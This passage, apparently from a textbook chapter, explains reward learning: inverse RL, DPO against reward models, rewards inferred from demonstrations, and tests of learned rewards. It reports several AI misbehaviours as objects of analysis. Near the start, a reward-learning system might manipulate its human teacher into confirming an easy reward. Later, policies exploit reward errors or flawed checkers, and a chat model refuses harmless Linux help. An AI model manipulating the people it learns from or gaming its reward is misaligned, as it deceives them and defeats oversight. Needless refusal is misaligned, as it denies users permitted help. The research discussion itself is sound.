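Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared demonstrations designed to teach with ordinary expert behaviour on a simulated grid, using 500 random rewards for each setting. The teaching demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and led to better behaviour afterwards. But a program produced these demonstrations. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) argues that for complicated robot tasks, people may find it easier to do the task well than to work out which demonstration would teach the robot most.

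Researchers also disagree about whether such a system would manipulate the person it learns from. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that it might pressure people into confirming whichever reward is easiest to satisfy. Paul Christiano replied that this shouldn't happen if the system treats people's preferences as fixed before it acts. For example, suppose the system assigns a 60% probability to the flower bed not mattering before it asks the driver. If it updates consistently, the average probability it expects to assign after any question must still be 60%, so it can't expect pressure to shift that probability in a chosen direction. The system does have an incentive to manipulate if the designer defines the driver's preference as whatever she says when asked, because getting her to approve F would then make F the better route.

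Armstrong answered that a bad model of people could produce much the same behaviour. If someone says at gunpoint that they are happy, a system with a sensible model of people would infer that they are lying, but one that assumes people are perfectly rational would infer that they enjoy being threatened. Christiano's argument addresses the incentive to manipulate, but the system can still learn the wrong reward if its model doesn't account for how pressure affects people's answers.

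## When a learned reward beats training directly on the human data

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that developers of the most capable language models almost always fit a reward model to human comparisons before training the policy, and that tests by academic, industrial and open-source groups favour this over the seemingly simpler route of training the policy directly on the comparisons. This is surprising because fitting a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any, and reinforcement learning on the fitted reward adds no human judgements.

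The advantage of a learned reward is most puzzling for text. A robot that practises collects new data about where its actions lead, but a language model's transitions are already known, so practice doesn't provide even that data.

### Two ways to skip the reward model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on prompts paired with good responses written by people or a stronger model. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to email a professor about a late assignment, and the response includes a polite draft. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) shows that this is behaviour cloning. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated response $y$, training raises $\log\pi(y|x)$, the sum of the log probabilities of the response's tokens. This objective heavily penalises a model for giving a demonstrated response a very low probability, but penalises it less for putting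 probability on responses the demonstrator would never give. A model that can't match the demonstrator exactly therefore tends to spread its probability too widely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and co-workers introduced in 2023, trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$,

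$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. If $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one, the loss becomes

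$$L(\pi) = -\sum\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right).$$

Ordinary supervised learning can minimise this loss, without generating any new responses.

Suppose that in the invented driver's new town, the starting policy takes routes D and E equally often, the driver prefers E in 62% of comparisons, and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO then sets $0.1\log(\pi(E)/\pi(D))$ to $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or 0.49, so the trained policy takes E about 134 times as often as D. Fitting a reward first would make E's reward 0.49 higher than D's, and optimising that reward with the same penalty would produce the same policy.

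### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that this agreement is general under two idealised conditions. First, the reward model can express exactly those rewards that equal the sum of some available policy's log probabilities over the tokens of a response. Second, training always finds the exact optimum. Under these conditions, fitting the reward and then optimising it with an entropy bonus gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. With a KL penalty instead of the bonus, the result is DPO's policy, as long as the language model can represent it. The proof holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses.

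The condition about matching sets of rewards and policies is plausible, since the reward model is often the same kind of network as the policy.

A similar equivalence holds for demonstrations. The SPIN algorithm treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one. In its simplest form, its average update is the same as that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's own responses contribute nothing on average, because raising the probability of some means lowering the probability of others.

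### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues then compared the two routes on summarising forum posts, using models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons. For the offline version, they applied DPO to these comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model, and applied DPO to the summaries with the highest and lowest rewards. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same training settings, so only the pairs of summaries differed.

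The online version was clearly better when judged by GPT-4o, and its lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as Swamy and colleagues varied the number of comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any more human data. Online training also improved a measure based on the likelihood of the human data and the distance from the starting policy, so the result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's judgments.

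They examined five explanations before proposing their own.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that it isn't the whole story |
|---|---|
| The model's own responses are more informative | The reward model labels them using only the original comparisons |
| Offline training doesn't stay close enough to the starting policy | The gap appeared even though both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the result |
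| Reward models can learn from a wider range of data | Online training still helped when all the data came from one policy |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They also do better on familiar ones, which needs an explanation of its own |

Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which gives a whole summary one score, with a model whose score had to be a sum of token log probabilities. The ordinary model was more accurate on comparisons held out from training. DPO's version, which also measures those probabilities relative to the starting policy, was the least accurate. The ranking was the same when they used the models to pick the best of many new summaries. So with the same starting point and data, a network learned to score summaries more easily than it learned a policy.

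### Judging can be easier to learn than producing

Their explanation is that the rule for judging a result is often simpler than the rule for producing one. In a maze, for example, a program that judges routes only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a program that produces routes has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

If neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, and the reward is simpler than the policy, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. Learning a reward first adds no information to the comparisons, but it uses extra computation to narrow the search. Ng and Russell made much the same argument for inverse reinforcement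 learning when they called the reward the most succinct definition of a task.

DPO doesn't get this benefit, even though its formula contains a reward. For each token, it learns something closer to the value of an action, which depends on everything that might come later in the response. Computing values from a reward requires solving the task, but one line of algebra then converts those values into a policy. Learning the values directly is therefore about as hard as learning the policy.

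If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a response is no easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53, so that writing required almost no planning. Online training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. The use of GPT-4o to supply the comparisons can't explain this result, because online training still helped on full-length summaries when GPT-4o labelled the data.

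In the other test, they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. A reward model would have to memorise the reference for every post, and a policy that had memorised the references could simply copy them. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve. This test is less convincing because a reward model that can't see the reference may be too inaccurate to help, however hard the summaries are to write.

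Some direct evidence also suggests that judging summaries is relatively easy. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. But all these results come from a single task and fairly small models. The explanation also predicts that the gap will close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly, but the experiment did not show this, because the gap stayed the same at every data size.

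For very short outputs, DPO is probably the better choice because it takes less compute and performs almost as well as training with a reward model. A reward model should be more useful for long tasks that need planning. Swamy and colleagues also expect this, but they didn't test any such tasks.

### Rewards inferred from good answers

Demonstrations raise the same question, because supervised fine-tuning has already used them. Sun and van der Schaar collected GPT-4's responses to about 25,600 prompts that test harmlessness and 42,700 that test helpfulness. They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 on the harmlessness responses and a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma on the helpfulness responses, then inferred a reward by training a classifier, as in GAIL.

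Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to separate the small model's responses after fine-tuning from its responses before. These differ mainly in what fine-tuning changed, so the reward favours going further in the same direction, much as T-REX extrapolated from ranked demonstrations. The more obvious choice, a classifier that separates GPT-4's responses from the small model's, could rely on formatting or the verbs GPT-4 uses most, and the result would be a reward for sounding like GPT-4.

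They used this reward to select the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the selected response beat an ordinary one from the same model on 68% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 18%. For helpfulness, it won on 93% and lost on 3%.

A method that chooses from many responses has an advantage over a model that gets only one try, so a fairer comparison is with a reward model trained on preference data and used in the same way. Against that reward model, the reward inferred from demonstrations won 42% to 23% on harmlessness and lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, and the rest were ties. In this test, demonstrations were about as useful as preference data. However, GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, and Sun and van der Schaar didn't train a policy on the inferred reward.

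*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) took that further step with a method called PARED. It describes each response by eight features, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier weighs these features, their squares and their products to separate the demonstrations from the policy's responses, and its output is the reward. As the policy changes, PARED retrains the classifier on recent responses. An engineer can read the weights to see what the reward favours.

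In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy with the original model. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Training method | From the original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 79.0% | – |
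| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED added nearly seven percentage points to supervised fine-tuning. Its lead over DPO was smaller, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning won 57.9% of comparisons, and adding PARED raised this to 65.5%.

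The choice of features mattered a lot. When Wiliński and colleagues left out length, PARED reached 84.6% both from the original model and after fine-tuning, so length seems to account for PARED's poor result without fine-tuning. They also kept length but froze the classifier after its initial training. The frozen reward favoured long responses, and the policy's average response grew from 574 tokens to 1,480. The policy won only 58.1% of comparisons, against 85.8% when the classifier kept training.

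PARED's advantage over simpler methods didn't hold for every model. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, fine-tuning alone reached 50.1% and adding PARED afterward raised this to 61.8%, but reinforcement learning on just the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9%. Those scores come from a 27-billion-parameter model, so they contain information that the demonstrations don't. PARED is therefore good evidence that a simple inferred reward can be useful after fine-tuning, but it doesn't isolate how much more a system can learn from the demonstrations.

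In safety training data, common hazards also crowd out rare ones. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, inferred a separate reward for each of seven categories of harm from a balanced set of demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, they scaled the rewards according to each example's difficulty. They report better safety than all their baselines while maintaining usefulness. That gain reflects the balanced data and the scaling as well as the inferred rewards.

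### Learning to reason from answers alone

An expert's answer often leaves out the reasoning behind it. Supervised fine-tuning on such answers trains a language model to answer immediately. Training it to reason first would mean maximising the probability of the expert's answer summed over every possible line of reasoning, and there are far too many to add up. A reward that depends only on the answer avoids this sum, because the model can use whatever reasoning leads to a good answer.

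Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, learn such a reward with RARO, a method that uses reinforcement learning to train one language model in two roles. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it compares this answer with an expert's and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or calls a tie. The critic earns reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy earns reward when the critic picks its answer instead. A tie gives both roles part of the reward, so the critic doesn't have to guess when the two answers are equally good.

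Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (Countdown), solving general mathematics problems (DeepMath), and writing poems. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Task and model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best other method without a checker | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
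|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, letting the fine-tuned model write more tokens made no difference to its accuracy. RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096, because its model had learned to try combinations, check them and go back when they failed. This fits the argument that judging an answer can be easier than producing one, since it is much easier to check that an expression equals 24 than to find one that does.

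Checking a DeepMath answer can be as hard as solving the problem, but during training the critic can compare an attempt with the expert's answer. If a problem has only one correct answer, this comparison can largely replace checking. The critic also learned, to some extent, to judge attempts without the expert's answer. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 16 times and used the critic to run a knockout tournament between the attempts, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%.

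Poetry is closer to the tasks the method is meant for, and the method's relative gain was largest there. But the score depends entirely on GPT-5's judgement, and the model's poem still beat the expert's only one time in four.

### A robot that improves its own clone

Robots have more to gain from practice than language models do, because demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a cloned policy's mistakes. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) took π0.5, a large robot-control model from Physical Intelligence, fine-tuned it on demonstrations and froze it. They then cloned a much smaller policy from demonstrations and had the robot carry out the average of the two policies' actions. Only the small policy continued to learn.

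The reward comes from the small policy as it was after cloning:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \alpha\big(\log\pi_{\text{clone}}(a|s) - \log p(a|s)\big).$$

Here $p$ gives every action the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Watson and co-workers derived this reward in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023). If the clone matches an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model, $\tilde r$ is the expert's true reward plus a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the value of each state, so both rewards have the same best policy.

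Suppose there are four possible actions, $\alpha$ is 1, and the clone gives the demonstrated action a probability of 80% in a familiar state. The reward for that action is $\log(0.8/0.25)$, or 1.16. If the other three actions share the remaining 20% equally, the reward for each is −1.32. In an unfamiliar state, the clone is designed to fall back to equal probabilities, so the reward for every action is 0. A robot that has drifted away from the demonstrations can therefore get more reward by returning to familiar states and doing what the expert did there.

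Reinforcement learning often makes a good cloned policy worse before improving it, because the early value estimates are poor and push the policy in the wrong direction. Scherer and colleagues avoid this by starting with a policy that is already optimal for the initial reward and by training the value estimates on the demonstrations first.

They tested the method on six simulated manipulation tasks, with five training runs for each method. The sparse-reward baselines, which get no credit for partial progress, included an algorithm that started from the same cloned policy and also used the demonstrations. In the MimicGen tasks, this algorithm received −1 at every step until it succeeded. The learned reward outperformed these baselines, succeeding at least 90% of the time on five of the six tasks. The ICML 2026 abstract claims an improvement over π0.5 on all six, while the full paper claims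 only that the method "maintains or improves" performance. On a real robot, the method learned one task with less than 30 minutes of practice.

The simulator determines whether the robot has succeeded, so these results don't depend on an AI judge. But the simulator's success signal also ended each attempt during training, which gave the learner some information about the task from outside the demonstrations. The reward is designed to bring the robot back to what the expert did, so it is better suited to repairing a clone than to improving on the expert's technique.

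### Where a checker is enough

If a reliable checker exists and the system succeeds often enough to learn from the checker's feedback, there is little reason to infer a reward for correctness. With the largest model on DeepMath, reinforcement learning with the checker beat RARO by almost nine percentage points. Its lead on Countdown was about three points, which is too small to rule out chance.

Many tasks have no such checker. Cai and colleagues give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples, because their standards are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. They also describe work from 2026 in which a strong language model writes criteria for each task and a language model grades the answers against them. This extends automatic grading to more tasks, but the grade is still a model's judgement and doesn't prove that the answer is right.

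The robot tasks show that a learned reward can help even when success can be checked automatically. The simulator could detect success, but this gave the robot little to learn from until it first succeeded. The reward learned from demonstrations gave it feedback at every step.

A checker may also cover only part of what people want. Unit tests can show that a program returns the right output, but not that another engineer can read it. Damani and co-workers introduced a method called VARL in 2026, which Wiliński and colleagues describe as combining verifiable rewards with a classifier trained to recognise demonstrations. The method is meant to preserve qualities of the demonstrations that the checker does not measure, and to make it harder for the policy to exploit flaws in the checker. In a program that teaches mathematics, for example, the checker could reward correct answers while the classifier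 rewarded explanations like those of a good teacher.

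## Testing a learned reward

When no checker covers everything people want from a system, engineers have to test the learned reward itself. The most informative tests also take the most resources, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least and stop if the reward fails.

| Check, cheapest first | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on comparisons kept out of training | A poor fit or too little data | Errors on unfamiliar behaviour, and raters' own mistakes |
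| Scores for behaviour known to be good or bad | Wrong rankings in important cases | Cases the tester didn't think of |
| Distance from a trusted reward | Differences across many situations | Errors that the trusted reward shares |
| Training a fresh policy and judging what it does | Errors that optimisation exploits | Errors that matter only in other environments |
| Training again in a changed environment | Rewards that worked only in the original one | Problems in environments nobody tried |

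### Held-out comparisons

The usual first test is to set aside some human comparisons before training and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, report that reward models for language models typically reach a maximum accuracy of 60–75%. Nobody knows how much higher accuracy could go, because people often disagree. The invented driver prefers route E to route D in 62% of comparisons, so even her true reward would correctly predict only 62% of her choices between them.

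Held-out accuracy also averages over the kinds of behaviour in the test data, and optimisation can lead to behaviour that is rare there. The shortcut F across the flower bed has a true reward of −14.5 and a learned reward of −4.5. Suppose the learned rewards of A, B and C are exactly right, and the test data come from the imperfect copy of the driver, which takes F on 1% of mornings. The average error is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the model puts 97% of pairs of different routes in the right order. But a system that optimises the learned reward takes F every morning, and F's true reward is 9.5 lower than A's.

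We can work out how small the average error would have to be. The loss from optimising a learned reward is at most the error on the best route plus the error on the chosen one. If every route makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the test data, those two errors add at least $p$ times their sum to the average error $\varepsilon$, so

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

Here the limit is 0.1/0.01 = 10, close to the actual loss of 9.5. So if the test data include every option, a small enough average error guarantees a good policy. But no fixed average error is small enough for every test set. If F made up only 0.1% of the data, the average error would be 0.01 and the loss would still be 9.5.

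*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) draws the general conclusion that low training error does not guarantee low regret, the difference between the best possible return and the return a policy actually gets. For language models, a guarantee like the one above is useless, because most possible texts have almost no chance of appearing in any test set.

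A limit on the largest error would be more useful because, as Skalse proves, it limits the error in every policy's return. For example, if no reward is off by more than 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no return is off by more than 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. In a large task, though, nobody can check every reward to find the largest error.

### Behaviour already known to be good or bad

Zhou and Li call a reward aligned with a task if every acceptable policy gets a higher return under it than every unacceptable one. Nobody can check all policies, but one counterexample is enough to reject a reward. For example, the weights fitted to the driver's trips reward extra minutes, so a tester could reject them by scoring a long detour.

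The size of the differences between scores matters as well as their order. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training may push a language model to give the same right answer every time, such as "red".

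### Distances between reward functions

A tester who has a trusted reward can compare the learned one with it directly, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work well. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward and a large multiple of it can be very far apart numerically even though they rank all policies identically. A tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

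Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids this. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are two states and an action drawn at random. For the commuter, the bridge's potential of 5 adds 4.5 to the reward for arriving there. It also lowers the reward for every departure from the bridge by 5, which lowers the first term in the average by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The two changes cancel, and so do the potential's effects on the other terms.

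EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, scale or an added constant, 1 for opposite rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

The distance between two rewards depends on the choice of coverage. For the driver's single choice, the correction adds the same number to every route, so the distance can be computed from the correlation alone. The distance between her hidden reward and the fitted one is 0 over routes A, B and C, but 0.68 over A to E, weighted equally, where the two are almost uncorrelated.

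Gleave and colleagues' guarantee depends on coverage too. Suppose $K$ is large enough that $K$ times the coverage probability of every transition is at least the probability that the best policy for either reward makes that transition at any given time. The regret from optimising the learned reward is then at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}},$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ plays the same role as $1/p$ in the driver's example. With uniform coverage of a task with 100 states and 5 actions, $K$ could be as large as 50,000, and the guarantee would be very weak unless the distance were tiny. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones.

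EPIC's correction also samples states independently, so it may evaluate the learned reward on transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such transitions because their training data contained nothing similar. It proposes a distance called DARD, which uses the transition rule to choose more realistic transitions.

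STARC is a family of distances that also use the transition rule. They remove shaping, average the reward over the possible next states, divide by the reward's size and measure the remaining difference. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the worst-case regret, and that a large distance means the worst-case regret is high. They criticise EPIC for giving neither guarantee under their definition of regret, which covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD. But a STARC distance applies to one environment, while EPIC can be used when the environment may change.

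All these distances require a trusted reward, which is rare outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a very large set of human data, or comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weak evidence if all the methods used similar data.

### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, because this reveals the errors that optimisation exploits. The policy should start from scratch, since one trained alongside the reward may have learned from earlier versions of it, as happens with GAIL.

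If the new policy behaves badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Training on a known reward in the same environment helps to tell which. Even if the policy behaves well, the reward may be wrong about options the policy didn't need. The test also takes a lot of computation (each of Malik and colleagues' training runs took two days on 16 processors), so developers would like a benchmark score that predicts the result.

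### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so random guessing would get 25%. The best model in the 2025 paper averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on following precise instructions.

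Malik and colleagues tested whether these scores predict performance in two uses. In the first, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. *RM-Bench* (2024) also reports that reward models with higher scores on its own benchmark picked better responses in coding and mathematics.

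In the second, Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
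| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified very bad reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. The model with the highest score, 72.9, raised the average by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 55.6 produced the best policy. Other reward-model benchmarks had the same problem. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model, so even a difference in later training may be enough to make a reward model less effective. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of simply downloading the top scorer. The evidence on lineage is limited, since only three runs used a Llama-based reward.

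Downstream performance seems even harder to predict when preferences differ between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models fit individual users. Its ranking of the models had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with how well they picked responses and 0.37 with the results of using them in PPO. The two older benchmarks in the comparison did worse, at 0.14 or below.

### When a more accurate reward trains a worse policy

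*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the difference between picking responses and training on them. Picking the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are, because it changes the policy based on how far each response's reward is from the average.

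Suppose a reward model gives routes A, B and C rewards of −5.000, −5.001 and −5.002. The order is right, but the differences are 500 times smaller than in the driver's real reward, so training barely changes the policy. Multiplying the rewards by 500 would fix this. The problem is harder to fix if the model also gives enormous penalties to routes the policy almost never takes, because putting its rewards on a standard scale would still leave A, B and C almost equal.

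Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

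They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on several rewards, using another reward model's scores as the true reward. Some of the learned rewards came from comparisons of the policy's own responses and others from an existing dataset. The table shows some of the rewards, adjusted to a common scale.

| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses | Variance |
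|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned from half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Learned from the existing dataset | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward with differences compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. At first, training on a learned reward raised the true score faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward's variance and −0.51 with its accuracy on the dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including one the researchers deliberately compressed, so they don't mean that accuracy usually hurts training.

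Accuracy matters more in longer training. With the learned rewards, the true score stopped improving sooner and sometimes fell. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the largest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own score, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gains in the true score. The best reward model also depended on which policy was being trained. A useful test that needs little compute is therefore to measure both accuracy and variance on responses from the policy that will be trained.

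### Changing the environment

Good behaviour in one environment can hide a wrong ranking in the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The system chooses correctly as long as A is available. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, even though the user prefers B.

The changed environment should require choices that the original didn't. For the driver's system, the town with routes D and E would do this, but a town with almost the same trade-off between time and mud would reveal very little. A change can also make the test too easy. If the next state is random regardless of what the system does, every policy gets the same average return, so even a very bad reward passes the test.

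### Reading and editing a reward

If a reward is a weighted sum of a few named features, an engineer can inspect it before any training. The positive weight on minutes in the driver's fitted reward would look wrong at once. PARED's reward is similarly readable because it has eight features. But reading the weights can't reveal a missing feature, such as flower beds. A feature like "helpfulness" may also be the output of a language model, which is harder to inspect.

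*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning an editable reward without training any policy. A model learns to score how closely a state resembles the expert's data, and an adjustable function turns that score into a reward. Automated testers then search for states with suspicious rewards, and human experts review the results. Each correction to the reward must withstand further attacks and pass tests on known good behaviour before a person approves it.

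The paper demonstrates the idea only in a three-dimensional toy world, where a correction removes a false region of high reward that appears away from the expert's examples. The uses for robots and language models, and most of the testing system, are proposals. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that models based on stored examples are easy to edit but often generalise poorly, while deep networks generalise better but editing them may erase other knowledge.

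Separating the reward from the policy would make it easier to reuse and repair. But it also removes the optimiser that would have found the flower-bed shortcut, so the automated testers would have to find such cases. A better route that no expert has taken would also score badly, because the reward measures resemblance to the expert. In some uses, Malomgré and Simoens add the learned reward as potential shaping, so it can neither spoil a good task reward nor correct a bad one. For unsafe policies, they propose using it as a penalty instead.

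### Warning signs during use

If the learned reward rises while human ratings fall, the likely cause is overoptimisation. Engineers can miss this because, as Lambert and Calandra observe, they commonly assume that a model is improving as long as its reward is rising. Lambert and Calandra give the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, apparently because it confused stopping a program with killing a living thing. Raters can compare responses from before and after the rise to show whether the reward model misjudges the new behaviour. If raters still prefer the new responses but scores on independent tests get worse, the raters are probably missing something.

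When refitting the reward reverses earlier rankings, the old data may not have determined those rankings. An engineer can check by fitting the old data several times with different random starting points. If the rankings vary between fits, the old data don't settle them, and new comparisons should target those cases. If the rankings stay the same, the new judgements conflict with the old ones. The new judgements can be a correction, as when the driver's answer about the flower bed moved F from first place to last, but the raters or their instructions may also have changed.

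A learned reward that produces good imitation but transfers poorly usually depends on something specific to the original environment. It may contain shaping that no longer cancels, or it may confuse two features that always occurred together, as minutes and mud did on the driver's old routes. Zhou and Li also list as possible causes too few demonstrations and demonstrations recorded under different transition rules from those the learner faces. Before concluding that the reward is at fault, an engineer should train the same algorithm in the new environment on a simple reward known to be right. If that fails too, the problem is probably in the training.
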